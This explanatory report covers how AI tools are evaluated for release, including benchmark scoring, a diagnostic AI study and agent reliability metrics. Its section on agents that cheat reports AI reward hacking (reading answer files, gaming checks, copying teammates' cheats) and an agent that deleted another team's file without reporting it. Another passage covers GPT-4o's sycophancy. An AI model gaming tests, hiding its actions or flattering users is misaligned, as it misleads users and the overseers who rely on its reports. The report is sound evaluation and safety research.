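*Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (Rafe and Das, 2026) used the same survey to test whether people with such concerns have a better opinion of AI drivers. Among people with similar general attitudes to AI, those who worried more about speeding, drunk driving and other local dangers rated AI's driving slightly higher relative to humans'. But the worried people were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, which went with a lower opinion of its driving, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

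The survey recorded opinions at one time, so it cannot show that worry about traffic caused either effect. People who are anxious about dangerous drivers may also be more anxious about new technology. The survey also measured how well people expected AI to drive compared with humans, which is different from whether they would ride in a driverless car or allow one on their street. Still, the result gives companies little reason to expect that reminding people how badly humans drive will be enough to persuade them to accept self-driving cars.

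## How do companies decide that an AI tool is good enough to release?

Waymo could build its crash record only by putting cars on the road. Companies that make chatbots and diagnostic tools have the same difficulty before every launch, because a test of a few hundred questions will rarely reveal an error that happens once in 100,000 queries. At that point they mostly have average scores, plus separate tests for dangers they already know about.

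### From test scores to launch

OpenAI described how it usually tests a model before release in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff run the new model on sets of questions in areas such as mathematics and coding, and in-house experts talk to it to see whether anything seems wrong. Separate safety tests cover malicious requests and sensitive topics such as suicide. For the most capable models, the company also checks whether they could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. A small group of users then tries the new version, and OpenAI compares their reactions with those of people using the old one.

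The benchmark scores in a launch announcement mostly serve as comparisons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can explore unfamiliar environments and solve problems there, the model scored 99.9% and was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. OpenAI released the model to some organisations first and to paying ChatGPT users over the next few days.

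A model that solved all 300 independent tasks in a test could still fail on 1% of similar tasks, by the 3/n rule. A staged release can reveal a fault that affects many people, but a rare error may go unnoticed for much longer than a few days.

Published error rates also depend on choices that buyers can't see. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement from launch day. At 3:11 p.m., it gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By 5:20 p.m., the figures were 2% and 9.4%, so the new model's advantage had grown from about threefold to nearly fivefold. OpenAI said it had made fixes so the numbers would reflect its best estimate of performance. The later figures may well be more accurate, but a buyer who needed a rate below 3% would have ruled out GPT-6 Astra before the change and not after it.

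### The case for 83%

An average is most persuasive when a tool beats the people it would assist by a wide margin. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced such a result, which the journal *Science* published in October 2026. The company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

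*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the test. The system or doctor starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model holds the full case file and reveals only what the diagnostician requests. If the file doesn't include a requested test, this model makes up a realistic result, because answering "not available" would hint that the diagnostician was on the wrong track.

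MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who objects to wasteful tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, used without the panel, suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered $3,431 of care including a brain scan, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and diagnosed the case correctly for $795.

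In the 2026 results, the system's errors could be somewhat more harmful than doctors' errors and the system would still do less expected harm. Doctors were wrong on 64% of the hard cases and the system on 17%, so the system's errors would have to be about 3.8 times as harmful on average to do as much expected harm as the doctors' errors. For the emergency cases, they would have to be about 2.7 times as harmful. On these figures, a hospital that rejected the system because of its error rate on hard cases would be relying on doctors who are wrong on those cases more often.

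### What the other 17% could do

The 2025 version of the study grades wrong diagnoses by how bad they are. Another language model grades each diagnosis from 1 to 5, and grades 4 and 5 count as right. A diagnosis graded 3 has the right general type of disease but contains a major error, and one graded 2 would fundamentally misdirect the doctors' investigation. Following a diagnosis graded 1 "would likely lead to harmful care". Physicians checked 112 of the grades and disagreed with the model about whether the diagnosis was right in only five cases. In four of those, the model had graded as wrong a diagnosis that the physicians considered right.

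However, the results section reports only the share of diagnoses that received a 4 or 5, so a reader can't tell whether the rest were near misses or dangerous mistakes. If a tenth of the doctors' errors received a 1, they would make 6.4 such errors in 100 hard cases. The system would make just as many if 38% of its errors received a 1. The headline scores don't rule that out, although the system's errors would have to be far worse than the doctors'. Microsoft could settle the question without another experiment by publishing how many diagnoses received each grade.

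The test also includes no patients who are healthy or have a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system diagnoses a disease that isn't there. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 people, of whom ten have a disease that is very hard to diagnose and the rest are healthy. Given its advantage on hard cases, the system would correctly diagnose about five more of those ten than doctors would. If it also wrongly diagnosed a serious disease in one more of every 100 healthy people than doctors do, about ten more people would go through needless tests or treatment.

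The human baseline is weaker than the care a hospital would provide. The 21 doctors in the 2025 study were generalists, who might normally refer such cases to a specialist. They spent about 12 minutes on each case and could not search the internet, ask a colleague or abstain. They averaged 20%, and Microsoft's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) advertised a system more than four times as accurate. In the 2026 study, doctors scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with them, according to Park (2026) in the Korean outlet iNews24. The system was only 2.3 times as accurate as doctors with references, although its own score had barely changed.

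Companies also choose which part of a doctor's work to test. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Arya Rao and colleagues, who found that language models were much better at naming the final disease than at listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Doctors use that list to decide which dangers to rule out first, so a tool that eventually names the right disease could still miss an emergency.

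Microsoft has not treated its AI diagnostic system's 83% benchmark score as proof that the system is ready for patients. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. The company has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which could measure delays, unnecessary treatment and injuries as well as correct diagnoses.

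### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Doctors had nothing to gain from admitting they were unsure in the diagnostic test. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most AI benchmarks have the same flaw and that it helps explain why chatbots make things up. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces language models' false statements to two stages of development. A model first learns to produce plausible text from a huge collection of writing. If nothing in that collection distinguishes a true statement from a false one, as with the birthday of someone it barely mentions, the model will sometimes produce the false one. Developers then tune the model to do well on tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

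If the model's chance of being right is p, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero. Guessing therefore scores higher on average even when p is 1%. The next table compares two imaginary models that each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly.

| | Abstains when unsure | Always guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 640 |
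| Wrong | 0 | 360 |
| Declined | 400 | 0 |
| Average accuracy | 60% | 64% |
| Right minus wrong, per 100 questions | 60 | 28 |

The guesser wins on average accuracy and makes 360 more errors. A penalty for wrong answers can reverse the ranking, as the last row shows. If each wrong answer costs k points, the average score from answering is:

p − k × (1 − p)

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points, and declining to answer scores zero. A model whose probability of being right is p then gains from answering, on average, only when p is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). With a penalty of one point, it should answer when it is more than 50% sure. With nine points the threshold is 90%, and with 99 points it is 99%. The penalty plays the same role as severity in a calculation of expected harm, but if the whole test uses a single penalty, an invented birthday loses as many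 points as a lethal dose.

Kalai and colleagues want the operators of existing benchmarks to change their scoring, because a separate hallucination test would leave the most influential rankings still rewarding guesses. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA for science and SWE-bench for programming. The case for penalizing wrong answers is weaker in programming, where a developer can often run code to see whether it works, so a failed attempt may do little harm and a lucky one can be valuable.

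### Three scores, three winners

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) makes the same exception for programming but penalises wrong answers in its test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience. It publishes three results for each model: average accuracy, a net score (right answers minus wrong ones, per 100 questions), and what it calls the hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers, as opposed to abstentions, among the questions the model did not answer correctly.

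When the test came out in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question incorrectly than correctly. A program that declined every question would have had a net score of zero and beaten all but those three. Later models did much better, but a different model led on each measure in one set of Artificial Analysis results from 2026.

| Measure | Best model | Result |
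|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% |
| Net score | GPT-6 Astra | 44 |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | MiniCPM5-1B | 1% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had a net score of 43, so it must have answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and declined about 9%. It therefore guessed wrongly on nearly three-quarters of the questions it could not answer. GPT-6 Astra answered fewer questions correctly but also made fewer errors, and finished one point ahead. MiniCPM5-1B scored 1% because it nearly always abstains when it doesn't know the answer. It is a very small model, and the low rate doesn't mean it knows much.

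According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the best accuracy to 79% by autumn, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4%. Artificial Analysis's November 2026 post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* put the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. At those rates, if each model failed to answer 400 questions correctly, Gemini 4 Argon would give 16 wrong answers and GPT-6.2 Astra would give 236.

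A high hallucination rate does not necessarily mean many errors, because the rate leaves out the questions a model gets right. A model with 95% accuracy and a 59% hallucination rate would be wrong on about 3% of all questions. OpenAI's figure of 2% for GPT-6 Astra came from a different test of an earlier version, so it doesn't contradict the 59%. Someone who checks every answer may reasonably choose the most accurate model and put up with its guesses, but a person who will act on the answers unchecked has more reason to choose a model that abstains.

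### A launch that passed its tests

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning too quick to flatter and agree with users. According to OpenAI, the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

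The benchmark results for OpenAI's update had generally looked good, and early users liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch and trusted the positive results, a decision it later called wrong. User approval was a particularly poor safeguard against sycophancy because people tend to like being told they are right. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which may have made the problem worse.

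OpenAI then said it would treat problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliability as formal reasons to block a launch, even if the average results were good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' judgment, and offer an optional trial phase in which users could give feedback before release. A sycophancy test mainly protects against a repeat of this failure. Letting testers' doubts stop a launch is more useful, because testers may notice a problem that nobody has written a test for yet.

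AI tools sometimes invent court cases. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a tracker that had recorded 1,345 incidents of fabricated citations in court by April 2026, involving 509 lawyers, 16 judges and 803 people representing themselves. Legal publishers responded with tools that search databases of real cases. In an early comparison, two of these tools gave incorrect information 17% to 34% of the time, compared with 43% for OpenAI's GPT-4.

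That improves average accuracy, but the remaining errors can be harder to catch. One lawyer told Cheong and colleagues that the specialised tools often cite real cases that don't support the point. Catching this kind of error requires reading the case, whereas an invented case can be caught just by looking it up.

### When checking takes longer than the work

Companies often tell users to check the output, which works only if checking is much quicker than doing the job. Cheong and colleagues interviewed 17 people with experience in US public defence, which provides lawyers for defendants who cannot afford one. Sixteen were eager to use AI to make sense of evidence. One described receiving 12 hours of video from prosecutors, of which probably ten were unrelated to the crime.

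All 17 wanted a person to verify what the AI produced. Cheong and colleagues agree that human oversight matters but point out that tasks differ too much for a blanket rule to check everything. Checking the citations in a court filing might take two hours, but checking whether a tool has found every important event in 200 hours of video could mean watching all of it, which would undermine the purpose of using the tool.

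A tool could sort 99.9% of the 12,000 minutes in the 200 hours of recordings correctly and still miss the minute that shows the client is innocent. If it flags five hours, a lawyer can watch those and discard the false alarms, much as some defenders already search an AI transcript for keywords and then play the original recording at that point. But to be sure the tool missed nothing, the lawyer would have to watch the other 195 hours. Watching a random ten of them would give only about a 5% chance of seeing that minute.

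But public defenders often don't have time to watch everything without AI either. Some in Louisiana have had as many as 1,000 clients. If a lawyer can watch only 20 of the 200 hours, even a tool that misses one important event in five may find far more than the lawyer would. The tool should then be compared with a lawyer who has seen a small part of the evidence, and it may be worth using even though nobody can check all of its work. A lawyer who has time to watch everything should be much more reluctant to rely on it.

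### Why companies release imperfect tools

Companies make a similar argument about expected benefit. Dominic King, who leads health at Microsoft AI, told TechCrunch that the biggest problem in healthcare is the growing gap between demand for medical expertise and its supply (Sizov, 2026, in the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA). Nori and colleagues expect the largest gains in remote and poorly funded places. If the alternative is no diagnosis, a tool doesn't have to match a team of specialists to do more good than harm. That argument is weaker in a city hospital with specialists on site, so the same score could justify release in one place and not in the other.

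Companies also say they need real use to improve their tools. People ask questions that no benchmark contains, and a few days of public use exposed GPT-4o's widespread flattery. But the first users suffer from a tool's errors, and the company learns only from the errors that somebody notices. A defender who never sees the minute of video that a tool left out will not report it, and the tool's maker may go on believing that the tool works well.

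Competition gives companies another reason not to wait. Sizov notes that Google and OpenAI have also claimed that their systems match or outperform doctors. A company that delays may lose customers to a less careful rival, and its caution would then protect few people. But if every company acts on this reasoning, none will do the longer tests that might reveal severe errors.

Competition also affects which errors companies try to reduce. A developer whose model starts abstaining on difficult questions will fall in any ranking by average accuracy, even if its users suffer fewer harmful mistakes. The scoring change that Kalai and colleagues propose would let a company compete by being careful, which is a good reason to adopt it. Buyers can also encourage care by asking for the number of severe errors along with the average. They need those numbers even from a certified company. Microsoft AI's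 *Our values in operation* mentions clinicians, outside reviewers and certification under ISO/IEC 42001 for its health products. That standard covers how an organisation manages AI, so a certified company may have good procedures for finding errors, but a hospital can't learn from the certificate how many of them could injure a patient.

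## How can reliability be measured beyond average accuracy?

Most benchmark scores come from a single attempt at each task, so a buyer can't tell from them whether the tool would succeed on a second attempt or if a customer worded the request differently. Researchers have begun to find out by repeating tasks, changing the conditions and asking systems how confident they are. A buyer can learn a good deal from their results about everyday errors, but much less about rare, severe ones.

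### At least once or every time

Developers use two similar-looking measures for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k tries at a task, and pass^k is the probability that it succeeds every time. If its chance of success on the task is p and the tries are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

An agent's score on a whole benchmark is the average over the tasks.

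Pass@k suits work where someone can recognise a good result. A programmer with a thorough set of tests can ask for five versions of a function and keep one that passes. Pass^k suits work where every attempt takes effect, such as issuing refunds. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) would count an attempt as a success only if it also leaves the records correct and causes no side effects.

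Suppose two agents each average 90% accuracy. One always solves the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest, while the other has a 90% chance of solving each task.

| | Steady agent | Variable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| pass@5 | 0.90 | 0.99999 |
| pass^5 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

The variable agent's pass@5 score is almost perfect, but in five tries it would fail at least once on 41% of tasks. If it handled refunds, two customers with identical cases could get different answers. The steady agent is easier to manage because its owner can find the tasks it fails and give them to a person. But a user who can spot a wrong answer and try again may prefer the variable agent, since retrying never helps with a task the steady agent can't do.

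The consistency scores in the last row use a formula from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*:

consistency = mean of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

A task gets a consistency score of 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. An agent that always fails at every task therefore gets a perfect score, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy.

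Estimating p from a few runs makes agents look more consistent than they are. With five runs per task, the variable agent would score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64, and an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.20 instead of 0. An earlier version of the formula made agents look less consistent than they are. It gave zero to every task with both successes and failures, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's results. The current formula gives 0.36 to a task with four successes in five runs.

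Five runs also give little evidence of how reliable an agent is on any single task. An agent with only a 55% chance of solving a task would still succeed in all five runs about 5% of the time.

### Twelve measures of an agent

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University drew four questions from how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear reactors and railways. Does the system behave the same way each time (consistency)? Does it keep working when conditions change (robustness)? Can it predict when it is likely to fail (predictability)? How bad are its failures (safety)? They turned these into twelve measures and applied them to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

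The models worked as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require steps such as browsing the web and reading files, and people typically get more than 90% of them right. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers who want to book, change or cancel flights. Other researchers had found errors, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

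Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also wrote five new versions of each request, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users, and ran tests in which tools failed or data arrived in a different format. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The table gives the range of Princeton's scores for the 15 agents, where 1 is the best possible.

| Measure | How it works | Lowest and highest score |
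|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Mean of (2p − 1)² | 0.55–0.87 |
| Choice of actions | Similarity of the mix of actions between runs | 0.77–0.90 |
| Order of actions | Similarity of their sequence between runs | 0.58–0.78 |
| Use of resources | Steadiness of cost, time and similar quantities | 0.68–0.81 |
| Tool faults | Accuracy with faults ÷ normal accuracy | 0.81–1.00 |
| Changed formats | Accuracy with new formats ÷ normal accuracy | 0.82–1.00 |
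| Rephrased requests | Accuracy after rephrasing ÷ normal accuracy | 0.76–0.96 |
| Calibration | 1 − average gap between confidence and success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Discrimination | How often a success had higher confidence than a failure | 0.54–0.75 |
| Brier score | 1 − mean squared gap between confidence and result | 0.43–0.84 |
| Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation | 0.67–0.99 |
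| Harm | 1 − mean severity of the violations | 0.39–0.88 |

The high scores for coping with tool faults are less impressive than they look. The researchers injected a fault into 20% of tool calls, but in their pseudocode the test program itself then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three retries fail in only about 10% of cases, so the agent would have to deal with a fault in about 2% of calls.

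### Two years of progress

Average accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The tests predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so the newest models may do better.

Overall reliability is the mean of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Across the 15 agents, it ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, while average accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. The range in reliability is narrow partly because robustness was high from the start. The least reliable agent scores 0.92 on robustness and the most reliable scores 0.94, while their consistency scores differ by 0.10 and their Brier scores by 0.41. A small rise in overall reliability can therefore hide a large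 improvement in one component, so a buyer would do better to look at the component scores.

The agents' consistency remained modest. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten of the 14 more accurate agents, probably because it failed the same tasks every time. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a large model has more ways to approach a task and so varies more from run to run. Agents tended to take similar actions each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

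Rephrasing requests affected performance more than most technical changes did. The lowest score for rephrased requests was 0.76, which means an agent that solved 50 tasks as originally worded would solve about 38 after rephrasing. A company that tests an agent only with its own staff's neatly written requests could easily miss this drop.

Calibration clearly improved. Older models often reported high confidence on tasks they had failed, while newer ones, especially Anthropic's Claude models, reported confidence closer to their actual success rates. But the agents were severely overconfident on τ-bench, where only the newer Claude models had made modest progress.

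An agent that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence after every task is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't discriminate between right and wrong results, so its user can't tell which 30% to check. Random confidence ratings would score about 0.5 on discrimination. The most accurate of the 15 agents scored 0.54, so its confidence was almost no help in finding its errors. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones.

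The Brier scores support the same conclusion. An agent with 80% accuracy could report 80% confidence after every task and get a Brier score of 1 − 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.84. The most accurate agent's own ratings scored 0.81. By the same calculation, only three of the 15 agents scored better than they would have by always reporting their average accuracy. The comparison is slightly unfair because an agent doesn't have its average in advance, but a company that has tested the agent does, and for most of these agents the average was more informative than the agent's own confidence ratings.

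Researchers might find more failures by training a separate program to predict them or by looking for signs of uncertainty inside a model. Rabanser and colleagues used self-ratings instead because most customers have no access to a model's internal workings.

### A safety score that is also an average

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because averaging it with other qualities could hide rare but severe violations. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% might still have a high overall score. They therefore report safety separately and treat it as a hard constraint, so better results elsewhere cannot offset any decline in safety.

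Their separate safety score is itself an average, though:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × mean severity of the violations)

An AI judge, GPT-4o, checks the record of each task for violations such as an incorrect refund or a cancelled booking that the customer wanted to keep. The researchers convert its ratings into a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits a violation of severity 0.25 in 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25, or 0.99, and so does an agent that commits one of severity 1 in 1% of tasks. Over 1,000 tasks, an agent that issues 40 slightly wrong refunds could therefore get the same score as one that deletes ten databases.

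This happens in the real results too. Two agents in the tracker each broke a rule in about 4% of tasks and have a safety score of 0.98, but the mean severity of the violations was 0.29 for one and 0.55 for the other. The most accurate agent broke a rule in about 1% of tasks, yet its safety score rounds to a perfect 1.00.

The severity scale makes the problem worse, because the most serious violation counts only four times as much as the mildest. Under the judge's instructions, exposing personal data scores 6 to 8 out of 10, which converts to a severity of 0.5. A leak of a customer's private details therefore counts as much as two minor errors, though another reasonable person might count it as much as a thousand.

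Conditional value at risk, the mean over the worst cases, would distinguish the two imaginary agents. In the worst 1% of tasks, mean severity is 0.25 for the agent with frequent small violations and 1 for the agent with rare severe ones. Aviation regulators avoid the problem by setting a different limit for each class of failure. The American target for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours, and a low rate of minor faults does not make up for missing it.

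Neither method works if the test is too small to contain a severe violation. Running each of the 26 τ-bench tasks five times gives 130 runs, and an agent that deleted a database once in 1,000 runs on average would have an 88% chance of completing all 130 without doing so.

### How far the results apply

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do. The trends differed between the two, so a third might show different trends again. They also used only one scaffold (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools) per benchmark. Pan and colleagues cite other researchers' experiments in which an agent's reliability depended on the scaffold as well as the model. A buyer should therefore test the whole product, because a model's good score may not carry over to the product built on it. The Princeton researchers plan to test popular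 products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

Another weakness is the use of an AI judge, which the researchers accept so that they can examine so many records. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that AI judges and human inspectors can both be unreliable at detecting misconduct by agents. In the Princeton study, this affects the safety scores but not the other measures, because a program decides whether an agent succeeded. The program checks the airline's database in τ-bench and compares the agent's answer with the correct one in GAIA.

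A more basic objection is that nobody needs to measure reliability separately, because a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. An agent that is always right is consistent, but Rabanser and colleagues reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that developers keep writing harder benchmarks as the old ones become easy.

The objection is partly right, because very high accuracy does force an agent to be consistent. An agent with average accuracy a cannot have an outcome consistency below (2a − 1)², which is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. But very high accuracy doesn't limit how severe the remaining errors are.

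Consistency is also not always desirable. Someone who asks for party ideas doesn't want the same list every time. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that users weight each measure to suit their purpose or leave it out. This is sensible, but it makes it harder to compare companies' overall scores.

### Agents that pass by cheating

Repeated tests can mislead if an agent passes without doing the work. An agent that looked up the answer every time would have a perfect pass^5. The Princeton researchers found three leaks in their own version of GAIA. Agents could open a folder containing the correct answers, file names revealed which benchmark they were taking, and websites hosted copies of the answers. In many cases, an agent had gone straight to one of those websites. The researchers closed all three leaks for the final version of the study.

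Reward hacking means satisfying a task's checks while violating its purpose. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often agents do this. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives, for each of 20 models, the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table shows eight of these models. The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash are as reported by the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA (2026).

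| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

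The differences between models are large enough to matter to a buyer, but these rates are averages too. An agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%. A company whose work resembled that scenario would encounter cheating far more often than 0.8% of the time. The rate also counts all cheating equally, however serious it is.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own count of cheating in cybersecurity tests. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to a 2026 article in the Chinese outlet Zhidongxi. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, with 67 attempts in 475 runs. Asking the models whether they had broken the rules did not reliably reveal cheating. AISI counted the attempts with an AI monitor, which may have missed some, so it treats the rates as minimums. The tasks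 and models differ from Gray Swan's, so comparing the rates directly would mean little.

Efroni addresses the problem of unreliable judges by planting loopholes in the tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This should accurately count uses of the planted loopholes, but it can't count uses of loopholes that the test's designers overlooked, which may matter most after release.

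A failure rate measured on single agents may also be much too low for a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected.

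In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When failures are correlated like this, the common method of multiplying agents' error rates can underestimate a team's error rate. Suppose one agent errs on 5% of tasks and a second agent misses 5% of errors when it checks the work. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.25%. But if the checker runs on the same model and misses every error the first agent makes, the true rate is still 5%. Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying the rates without evidence that the failures are independent.

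### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Under the 3/n rule, ruling out a failure rate above one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without a failure. None of these tests comes close to that number, and an agent may need several minutes for each run. Researchers can learn more from fewer runs by making failures more likely or by studying the cases that come closest to failure.

Engineers have long tested machines under unusual heat, load or vibration to make them fail sooner. Pan and colleagues recommend similar accelerated tests for AI, using corrupted memory, misleading web pages or tools that stop working. Suppose an agent fails severely in 5% of runs when its memory contains a corrupted file, and such files turn up in one real task in 10,000. The expected rate of this failure in real use is then:

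0.05 × 0.0001 = 5 per million tasks

A few hundred runs with corrupted files could give a rough estimate of the 5% failure rate. Ordinary tasks would produce only one such failure in 200,000 runs on average. But testers still have to find out how common corrupted files are. If they turn up in one task in 1,000 rather than one in 10,000, the failure is ten times as frequent. The method also misses failures under conditions that nobody thought to test.

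Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a test. A chatbot may refuse every dangerous request in the test, but some requests will have brought it closer to complying than others. The researchers estimate the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

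They use extreme value theory, which hydrologists also use to estimate floods larger than any on record. The theory suggests that the highest values of −log(−log p) should rise in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers.

| Number of queries | Probability of the behaviour for the riskiest query | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) | measured |
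| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 (10⁻²) | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 (10⁻¹) | forecast |

Each tenfold increase in queries halves the exponent. A developer who ran the first 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see no failure, and might release the model. But according to the forecast, at least one of 100,000 user queries is likely to have about a 10% chance of producing the behaviour. A developer can calculate the probability of a specific reply, even when it is very small, from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word, without waiting for the reply to appear.

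Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict several kinds of unwanted behaviour, including help with making dangerous chemicals, for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. A developer who tested 1,000 queries could therefore forecast behaviour across up to a million, which is still a tiny fraction of a popular chatbot's daily traffic.

The forecast depends on the line staying straight beyond the data. It also depends on users asking the same kinds of questions that are in the test, and someone trying hard to misuse the model will ask different ones. The researchers must define the behaviour in advance, so the method can't predict a failure that nobody has imagined. It estimates how likely a behaviour is, so the developer must judge how much harm it would do.

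After release, a company can count failures in real use, but it also needs to record how much people used the tool, because ten failures in 1,000 tasks is a far worse result than ten in a million. Even with both records, an apparent improvement may not be real. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 on which test cars from four companies left self-driving mode in California. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to be falling slightly, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent. After the researchers allowed for this extra variation, the decline was small enough to be due to chance.

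A longer record would normally settle the question, but AI companies like Waymo often change their products before they can collect one. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever a company changes the model, its instructions or its tools.

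## Can an AI tool be made reliable on each query?

Even repeated testing gives only an error rate over many queries, while a user wants to know how reliable the tool is on their own query. A per-query standard would limit the chance of error on every query to, say, 1%, so a medical tool could not offset bad answers about rare diseases with excellent answers about colds. Nobody can guarantee such a limit for open-ended questions. But a tool can pass risky queries to a person or return several possible answers, and its owner can limit the damage from a wrong answer.

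### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a check costs C and always catches an error, and an error that gets through costs L. If the probability of an error on a query is p, acting without a check costs p × L on average, while checking costs C. Skipping the check is therefore cheaper only when:

p × L < C, or p < C/L

If a check costs $5 and an error costs $500, a check is worth its cost only when the risk of error is above 1%. An office that knows only that its tool errs on 0.5% of queries on average would never check. But suppose 90% of queries carry a risk of 0.1% and the other 10% carry a risk of 4.1%. The average is still 0.5%, but the risk for the second group is far above 1%, so those queries are worth checking.

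| Policy | Checks, per query | Errors, per query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | $0 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Check everything | $5.00 | $0 | $5.00 |
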